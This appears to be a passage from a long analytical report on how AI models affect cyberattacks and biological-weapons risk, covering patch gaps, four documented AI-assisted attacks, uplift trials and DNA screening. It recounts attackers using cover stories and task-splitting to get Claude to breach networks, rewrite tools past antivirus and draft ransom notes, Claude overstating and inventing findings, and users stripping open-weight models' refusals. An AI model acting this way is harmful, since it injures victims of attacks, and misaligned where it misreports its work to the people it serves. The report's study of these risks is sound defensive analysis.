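Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit the flaws they repair, which more powerful models had found. A small attacker can therefore get some of the benefit of a frontier model without access to it, by reading the fixes others made with its help. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but each published fix reduced that lead until users installed it.

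The number of fixes in the gap at any time is roughly the number published each day times the length of the gap in days. If Mozilla publishes seven times as many fixes and the gap stays at 19 days, attackers have seven times as many to study. To keep the number constant, Mozilla would have to cut the gap to less than three days.

Looking for flaws is still worthwhile, since the exposure lasts days or weeks and the repair is permanent. But a better model can't give defenders much more protection until they also deliver updates faster. Pilz and colleagues argue more generally that when a field approaches a performance ceiling, defenders can't count on a better model, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. If a cheap open-weight model could turn every fix it read into an exploit, Mozilla would gain little in this race from a model twice as good.

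Ament and colleagues do not say which side open-weight models help overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that an overall verdict would probably not be very useful, because governments and companies should try to help defenders either way. The most obvious way to help defenders with the patch gap is to shorten it.

### How Mozilla and Google shortened the gap

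Until May 2026, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller update in between. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced a weekly slot for updates, partly because finished fixes were waiting weeks to reach users. Mozilla then halved the time between major versions to two weeks, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September (*Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026). All six versions that GLM-5.3 compromised came out after both changes, so weekly updates were still too slow to stop an attack that takes two days at most.

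Chrome began shortening its gap earlier. BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* gives the gap as 35 days originally and 15 days after Google moved to fortnightly security updates. In 2023 Google moved to weekly updates, which it expected to deliver fixes three and a half days sooner on average. According to TechSpot, it announced a two-week cycle for major versions in March 2026. By July it was testing two security updates a week. If fixes are ready at random times, two evenly spaced updates a week would cut the average wait for the next one from three and a half days to less than two, which would still be long enough for GLM-5.3's fastest attack.

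Browser makers can't speed up releases indefinitely. They need a few days to test a new version, because a bad update could break the browser for millions of people. Mozilla also relies on volunteers to answer questions and translate help pages, and has warned them about burnout now that the quiet periods between releases are shorter.

Even an instant release would leave many people exposed, because they keep their browser open for days and an update takes effect only when they restart it. Google says it can assess, repair, test and release a fix in one or two days, so the wait for a restart may be a significant part of the risk. Google is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while it is running. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself to install an update if the user has closed all its windows.

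Another approach is to reveal less to attackers. Mozilla now keeps the tests that accompany a fix secret until the update ships, since they can reveal how the flaw works. It also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox's protection at different times, so that an attacker who learns of a flaw in one layer from its fix would have to find the flaw in the other without help. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start. Staggering the fixes wouldn't have stopped the attacks on the newest versions, in which GLM-5.3 found the other flaw without help, but it may work better now that Mozilla has repaired that flaw.

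Epoch AI recommends keeping the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship, which goes somewhat against open-source tradition. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowing about them prompts programmers to improve the code. Delaying publication by a few days would preserve most of that benefit if the project has enough trusted people to check the fix in private. Mozilla has enough, but a project with one volunteer may not.

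Browsers are also among the easiest products to update. Under Microsoft's automatic system for organisations, an update typically reaches 90 percent of a company's Windows machines in seven days, and a forced restart follows on day 11. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI is particularly worried about the software in routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and industrial control systems, some of which can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods. An attacker targeting these machines could spend a month turning a fix into an exploit with a weaker model, rather than having to do it within 48 hours.

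## Who has used AI in real cyberattacks

The Firefox experiment was a test, and nobody lost any files in it. Criminals and states have used AI in real attacks since at least 2025, and four cases have enough published detail to compare:

| Attacker | When | Reach | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal | Mid-2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month | Anthropic, from the use of its own model |
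| Chinese state group | September 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Anthropic, from the use of its own model |
| Russian-speaking individual or small group | January–February 2026 | Over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries | Amazon, from files the attacker left on an open server |
| North Korean state group, according to the FBI | June–October 2026 | One company, about $6.3 billion | Binance, from an alert about large transfers |

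The first three campaigns became public before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so those attackers had weaker models than the ones anyone can download today.

The number of organisations an attacker hits is a poor guide to the attacker's skill. The lone criminal hit more organisations than the Chinese state group breached, but the criminal picked easy targets, while the state group wanted particular ones.

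### Criminals with rented models

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand payment to keep it private. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote login points for weaknesses. Once inside a network, it collected passwords and advised the attacker on reaching more machines. When antivirus software caught one of the attacker's tools, Claude rewrote the tool.

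Claude also sorted the stolen records, used the victims' accounts to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of two or three days. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions some demands above $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody paid.

This attacker was probably not a beginner. Claude worked from a file of the attacker's preferred methods, with a seven-step checklist for each new network and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic later added that the attacker began with remote-access accounts that were already compromised. Claude therefore seems to have replaced the attacker's need for colleagues more than the need for experience. OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that work that once took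 a sophisticated team is now something "a single individual can conduct, with the assistance of agentic systems". Klein also said Claude carried out the operation "end-to-end", but Anthropic later said that people were still very much directing it.

The attacker in Amazon's case was less skilled. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers a campaign between 11 January and 18 February against FortiGate firewalls, which guard the entrance to an organisation's network. The attacker searched the internet for firewalls whose management page was open to the public, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the owner had a weak password and required no second login step. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls.

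The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and attack plans, and the other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. The attacker once gave a service the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. AWS judged that such a large and varied set of tools would normally come from a well-resourced team of developers.

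The attacker copied the full password databases of several organisations and went after their backup servers, which criminals often destroy before locking a victim's files for ransom. Amazon doesn't report that the attacker locked any files. The more than 600 firewalls belonged to a smaller number of victims, since some organisations owned several.

The attacker mostly failed against better defences. They wrote in their notes that some targets had installed the updates or closed the connections the attack needed, and that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't adapt an exploit that didn't work, and usually moved on to easier targets.

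For both criminals, then, the harm threshold depended heavily on the victim. Requiring a second login step would probably have kept the second attacker out of most of those firewalls. AI made it easy to try thousands of targets, which helps an attacker a great deal when some are poorly protected, but it helped much less against well-protected ones, at least with the models on sale in early 2026.

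### States with staff and time

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

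Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep.

The group was already well funded and professionally organised, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first break-in. But its tools were mostly free programs that security testers commonly use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that less experienced and less wealthy groups could now carry out similar campaigns.

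That is plausible for the break-ins, because software that coordinates AI agents is easy to copy once somebody has written it. But spying also requires people who can judge the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work, which an operator can discover by trying them. It also presented public information as important secrets, which takes more knowledge to recognise. An extortionist can judge the value of stolen data more easily, because a victim who pays confirms that it was valuable.

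The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was much bigger, but AI's part in it is easy to misunderstand. The company's first statement, *Security Incident Update* (30 October 2026), put the total at around $6.3 billion and suggested that the attacker had got in through one engineer's laptop. Four days later Binance published a longer and rather different account.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises that account. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September they contacted a second engineer through a recruitment site, posing as a company that didn't exist.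 At the end of an interview, they had this engineer download a coding test containing malicious software onto a work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a credential for installing programs on the wallet system. On 29 October the attackers used it to run their own program on that system, and within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours, partly because Binance had to invent a procedure for cancelling the attackers' permissions.

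The only AI in this account belonged to the victim. An attacker who takes over an employee's computer may also gain use of the employee's AI tools and whatever access those tools have to other systems. That is a new weakness in companies that adopt AI quickly, but it isn't evidence that a model gave the thieves a skill they lacked. The thieves may have used their own models to write the malicious software or to play the recruiter, but nobody has published evidence of it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that even the laundering, which moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, looked to Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic like ordinary automation supervised by people.

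The attackers did have experience and patience. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a hacking campaign called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies this. The FBI had previously blamed the same hackers for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 other threats with suspected links to North Korea that year. A state can keep paying people through dozens of failed attempts and wait five months for one to succeed.

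North Korea also shows that an actor can be small in one respect and large in another. It is a poor country with no known leading AI model, but it has almost a decade of practice at stealing cryptocurrency. It also uses rented AI in a less spectacular scheme. Anthropic found North Korean workers holding remote engineering jobs under false identities, although they seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without Claude. The regime previously had to train people for years to do this. These workers got more uplift from AI than anyone in the four attacks, although they stole only salaries.

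### The attacks that AI companies can't see

Anthropic found two of the four cases because the attackers were using its service. It acknowledges that it can see only what people do with Claude. Nobody receives a record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

Hackers who use a closed model have to keep opening fake accounts, and they leave a log of their targets and methods that investigators can read later. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run in private. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, as they already do with stolen passwords.

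Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals, though this doesn't prove that anybody carried out an attack. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described those discussions, also told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good. But he said this in June, two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

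A hypothetical example shows how far the published cases could mislead. Suppose 100 groups use AI in attacks, 60 with closed models and 40 with downloaded ones. AI companies catch half of the groups using closed models, and investigators discover a tenth of those using downloaded models through the attackers' mistakes. The public hears of 34 cases, and only four of them, or 12 percent, involve downloaded models. Now suppose 30 of the groups using closed models switch to downloaded ones the following year. The public hears of 22 cases, about a third fewer, although the number of attackers hasn't changed.

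Counts can also rise without an increase in attackers. The catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labelled groups under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Claude had many more users by then. More people may have been misusing it, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

Published cases probably also include too many careless attackers. The attacker Amazon described divided the work between two AI services, so neither company could see all of it, but stored plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could open. Amazon learned of the campaign from that server, not from either AI company, so a more careful person with the same tools might still be unknown.

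Investigators can sometimes tell from the code left behind that an attacker used AI. Amazon noticed comments that only repeated the name of each function, and programs that were elaborately formatted but broke in unusual situations. These clues become less useful as models write better code, and they don't show whether the model was rented or downloaded. If an attacker logs in with a stolen password, the victim may find no trace of AI.

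The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because AI companies and cloud providers choose which cases to publish, and an attack in which AI did almost everything makes a better report than one in which it corrected the spelling in a fraudulent email. The four cases are therefore good evidence of what some attackers have managed, but not of how common such attacks are.

### Lambert's prediction and "Black October"

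Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, went further and wrote in early autumn 2026 that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier, and Lambert argued that it had reached the level people feared, with little public evidence that much had changed. He did expect a leaked Mythos to cause more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly increasing the risk.

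A few weeks later came a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one called PHP2Shell and others in the software-development platform GitLab. People began to call it "Black October". On 30 October, the day after the Binance theft, Lambert returned to the subject. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes three warnings from April, two of which he had found exaggerated:

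- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster".
- Anthropic wrote in its Glasswing announcement that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".
- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers new ways into almost all software, and that "It would be chaos". Lambert considers this one more reasonable, although so far the chaos has been confined to people who run large digital products.

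Lambert largely stands by the original claim, but is "nervous about it" and says he isn't a security expert. He concedes that he should have said what "fine" meant. He thinks the word suits readers who already expected trouble but understates the trouble to everyone else. He now expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and he gives more credit to those who had calmly predicted one.

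This correction is honest, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to test, because whether things turn out "fine" now depends on what the reader expected. The original distinction between an acceleration and a sudden jump was more useful because someone could in principle measure it.

The release of GLM-5.3 was a poor test of what Wiblin and Anthropic had worried about, which was attackers getting Mythos in April, before its targets were repaired. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Mozilla, Oracle and many others had spent months fixing the flaws that Mythos, the better model, had found. A quiet September could mean either that Mythos was never very dangerous or that those early repairs worked.

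A month is also a short time to look for harm. The Binance thieves took five months from their first known step to the theft. A group that downloaded GLM-5.3 on the first day might still have been building its tools when Lambert first wrote.

The events of October don't give Lambert's critics much support either. Nobody has connected the Binance theft to an open-weight model, and North Korea was robbing exchanges long before any such model was worth using. Lambert makes a similar point about the cryptocurrency industry's long history of thefts. A disclosure usually means somebody found a flaw and told the people who could fix it, so if defenders search harder with better models, disclosures rise even if attackers do nothing new.

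### How to tell more flaws from more harm

The most direct evidence would be the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 serious flaws in one month and 5,000 in a later month. If attackers exploit 20 from the first group and 22 from the second, defenders are finding more flaws and harm has barely changed. If they exploit 100 from the second group, harm is growing as fast as discovery.

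It also matters who found each flaw first. A company may learn of a flaw from a researcher's report or from investigating a break-in. A rise in flaws discovered through break-ins would be much worse, because it would mean attackers were finding more flaws before defenders did.

Another good measure is the time between a fix and the first attack that uses it. If the usual delay fell to a few days across many products, AI would be a likely cause, since GLM-5.3 has turned fixes into exploits that quickly. This measure would still require records of attacks on small organisations, which often don't know how an intruder got in.

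Total losses are less helpful, because a single theft can dominate them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, according to Greig. If that total includes the Binance theft, a single night accounts for almost half of it. The average loss per attack also rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, so any effect of AI has to be separated from a trend that began before the models were very useful. The number of hospitals that cancelled operations, or of small firms that paid a ransom, would be a steadier measure.

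A heavy workload for security teams doesn't show whether attacks took place. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain in October and takes it as a sign that the system is working. The responders could have been equally busy repairing flaws that nobody had exploited or cleaning up after attacks. Records of how they spent their hours would show which.

Even a clear rise in harm wouldn't show that downloaded models had caused it. To show that, investigators would need access to attackers' own machines, or records from companies that host open-weight models for customers. Amazon got this kind of evidence only because one attacker left a server unsecured. Police who seize a gang's computers could look for model weights and saved instructions, and compare what the gang attempted before and after it had them.

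## Biological weapons: where computing power is not the main barrier

A cyberattack happens almost entirely on computers, so a model that writes a working exploit has done a large part of the attacker's job. Someone who wants a biological weapon has to produce something dangerous in the physical world and release it without getting caught or infected. Biology is therefore a good test of the argument about compute. Owning a million chips hardly brings a company closer to such a weapon, and a shortage of chips may not be what stops a small group.

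### What stops a small group

| Barrier | Where AI can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gathers scattered facts, explains them and answers questions | A beginner may not notice a wrong answer |
| Hands-on skill | Suggests why an experiment failed | Practice, and the judgement that comes with experience |
| Materials | Helps with planning | Suppliers' checks and laws on dangerous pathogens |
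| Equipment | Explains how to use it | Somebody has to buy it or get into a laboratory |
| Secrecy | Gives general advice | Every purchase, helper and extra month adds a chance of discovery |
| Money | Replaces some paid expertise | Most of the cost of laboratory work |

AI helps most with knowledge, somewhat with skill and much less with the other four barriers. If a hypothetical group has a 50 percent chance of getting past each of the six barriers, independently of the others, it succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If AI removes the knowledge barrier and raises the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 75 percent, the group succeeds 4.7 percent of the time, about three times as often. If the group has only a 1 percent chance of getting the materials, the same help still triples its chance of success, but only from 0.03 to 0.09 percent.

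A measured uplift is therefore weak evidence about danger until you know how strong the other barriers are. Forecasters seem to agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

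Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed at least 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had nearly all the resources a lone attacker lacks. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to a billion. It owned land, laboratories and companies that could buy equipment, and the head of its biological work had been a graduate student in the life sciences. The police were slow to investigate a religious group. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to attack people in and around Tokyo with two biological agents, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts.

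The cult never had an effective weapon to release. With one agent, it either started from a harmless strain or ruined the product while making it, and researchers still aren't sure which. With the other, it used a strain too weak to cause serious disease. It also had trouble spreading what it made.

The way the cult worked made these mistakes hard to correct. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, gave the work to a few trusted followers, kept it secret from most other members and wanted quick results. Those followers had little experience with the organisms they were using and nobody outside the circle to ask. The nerve gas programme went better largely because a capable chemist ran it, though its product was still impure.

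A good model might have spotted some of these errors, since several came from a lack of knowledge. It could not have supplied the cult with a dangerous strain, and Asahara might not have listened to it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect organised groups to gain more practical ability from AI than lone attackers do, because they can pool skills and infrastructure. Aum, however, had plenty of skills and infrastructure to pool and still failed.

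Aum is only one case, though, and an old one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that made-to-order DNA has since become cheaper and that standard kits and equipment are easy to get. Several of the six barriers would be lower for a similar group today, even without AI.

### What AI adds to a written plan

The easiest way to measure uplift is to have some people write a plan with AI and others without it, then have experts grade the plans. The research organisation RAND tried this with the models of summer 2023 and found no significant difference.

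Anthropic got a different result in 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. But with groups this small, two or three unusually good planners could change the average a lot.

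Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards are therefore weaker evidence of danger than people sometimes assume.

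Amazon ran a much larger trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes 527 participants who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them biological. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The experts who graded the plans did not know which group each plan came from.

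Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, and less sign of it there than in the other three fields. Only the radiological plans exceeded their threshold, and Amazon then changed the model until its plans no longer did. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert level or better in 19 percent of the biological cases, but their lowest average estimate of the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6 percent.

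These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The companies tested different models, and Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues list Anthropic's result for Opus 4 as an uplift of 2.53 times, but that is a ratio of average scores, which is an easier standard to meet than Amazon's.

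Later trials have moved towards trained people and newer models. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, PhD biologists with AI averaged 0.64 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

The right comparison for a new model is also shifting from search engines to the open-weight models already available. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found no statistically significant difference. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3, a new model adds only what it does better than Kimi K3, even if it helps much more than a search engine would. A series of releases could still add a great deal in total, even if each one adds very little to what was already available.

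### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of those participants had to carry out laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest published trial in which novices had to do so. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

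Each participant got 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. The main question was how many participants would complete the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
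| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with slight harm or considerable benefit, but probably rules out anything near a fivefold uplift from the models of that summer.

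AI appeared to help participants make partial progress. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and conversations and found that novices were held back in one of the central tasks by their choice of ingredients and method, a step they could do entirely at a computer. Many people had taken the trial as proof that the barrier was hands-on skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ingredients, but many had also requested several wrong ones and used them. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

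The success rate in the lab was therefore up to 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested ingredients had started with a workable combination and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, bad advice caused a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

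The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but a poor guide to those of late 2026, so it would be worth repeating soon.

### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based work, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

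Experts write test questions and include the details that matter. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know which details those are, so the model receives a worse question and gives a worse answer, and the novice may not notice that it is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were much less reliable when people asked questions badly. Some things are also easier to watch than to read about. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

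People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Their opinion of it fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Practical know-how that is hard to write down is called tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Somebody can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no written instructions describe takes years. Jia and colleagues think that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore weak protection.

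The evidence is mixed. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, and all eight participants in a 2024 Anthropic pilot did surprisingly well at simple laboratory work, with or without AI. These results support Jia and colleagues on individual skills. But only 9 of Active Site's 153 novices completed the three central tasks, even though somebody else had built and stocked the laboratory. Aum's failures also suggest that individual skills are not enough, because its members could operate equipment but couldn't tell that their product was useless.

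A real attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, but would also have to find materials and work in secret, which Active Site's trial did not require. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. It recommends that researchers start designing trials with experts.

Experts may be a more urgent concern than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training could gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. All five of the worrying cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Amodei's disturbed loner would need a lot of uplift to become dangerous. A trained biologist with bad intentions would need much less, though such people are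 rare, as Amodei argued.

### Small models that rules on compute can miss

Everything so far concerns general-purpose language models, which take enormous amounts of compute to train. Biologists also use specialised models that learn from gene or protein sequences instead of text. These can predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein, and they are much smaller.

Evo 2, one of the largest, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. It has 40 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every letter, which gives

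6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and well below the regulatory thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. Training would cost about $4.6 million, at $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed. The first Evo had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters, so the same calculation gives 1.3 × 10^22 operations and a cost of roughly $27,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

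Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that rules based on compute rest on the assumption that dangerous models will come from large, visible data centres. A regulator who watched only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would miss a model trained on a smaller cluster.

Most users don't need to train such a model. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the leading tools the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open. The survey found no relationship between how open a tool was and how much it could help with misuse, so developers apparently weren't restricting access to the riskier ones.

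People can also repurpose specialised models quickly. Researchers once took a model for discovering safe drugs, reversed its goal so that it looked for toxicity, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate poisons, though they had not made any of them.

The same caution applies to designs for living things. Scientists used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, thinks the result is much less novel than it sounds, because the scientists had given the model extra training on close relatives of the virus they wanted. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet turned an AI design into a working new human pathogen.

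Small models therefore weaken the argument about compute, but they don't do much for a beginner, who could neither judge a design nor build it. They matter more to people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. Language models could narrow the gap between these two groups by operating the specialised tools for their users. In one set of tests, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Ord made an exception for this kind of work, since somebody with a few hard questions can pay for a lot of inference on each. Users can also train away the refusals of a language model with open weights, such as GLM-5.2.

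### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Restricting training data might help control the risk if restricting compute can't. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of the training data so that the model would be bad at working with them.

Other researchers then trained Evo 2 further on 110 such viruses. The resulting model had some ability to identify virus variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving data out of training is not enough by itself, which is clearly right when the model's weights are open and anyone can download the missing data. But the recovered ability was modest, and the researchers needed both the data and the expertise to recover it.

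Most gene sequences are already public. Measurements of what particular genetic changes do to a pathogen are much scarcer, because they require laboratory experiments, often under strict safety rules. A small group that can rent a hundred H100s for a week still can't run those experiments, and more chips wouldn't replace them. Limiting access to new measurements of the most dangerous kind could therefore hold the group back more than limiting its access to chips.

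Such limits could also hinder vaccine developers, who need many of the same measurements, and a review process that takes months could be very harmful during an outbreak. Nobody can withdraw data that scientists have already published. Data controls also suit specialised models better than language models, which learn biology from textbooks and papers that are useful for many other purposes. Somebody must also decide which data are dangerous, and Chan and colleagues complain that developers and governments still lack clear, consistent boundaries even for which model capabilities are the most worrying.

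### Checking orders for DNA

Before a biological design on a computer can infect anyone, somebody has to turn it into physical DNA. Most people who need DNA order it from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the design from Claude, a downloaded model or a library book, so it is one of the few controls that don't weaken when a developer publishes a model's weights.

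Screening also has weaknesses. It has mostly been based on similarity to known threats, and AI can propose sequences that look different but have the same function. Chan and colleagues report a benchmark in which every AI agent tested beat the median expert on tasks that included getting designs past screening. People could also bypass the companies by making DNA on benchtop machines, unless the machines also check what they make. Gounder sees gaps in both American DNA screening and the federal rules for risky research.

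One careless supplier can undo the caution of the others, as with cloud companies that rent out chips. If 95 of 100 suppliers screen every order, an attacker needs to find only one of the other five. A legal requirement covering every supplier would therefore probably achieve much more than voluntary screening by the best companies. Screening also does little against an insider who already works with dangerous material, which is why Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate danger.

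Defenders do have an advantage here that Mozilla lacks. A screening company can update its own software in a day, without waiting for millions of users to update theirs, and can use the best available models to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. An attacker has to get a physical order past a check that may have changed since the last attempt, and each suspicious order gives the company a name and address to report.

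## The dispute over restricting open-weight models

DNA screening still works after a developer publishes a model's weights, but AISI points out that most other safeguards don't, because they depend on controlling access to the model. In the summer of 2026, this led to a public dispute over whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

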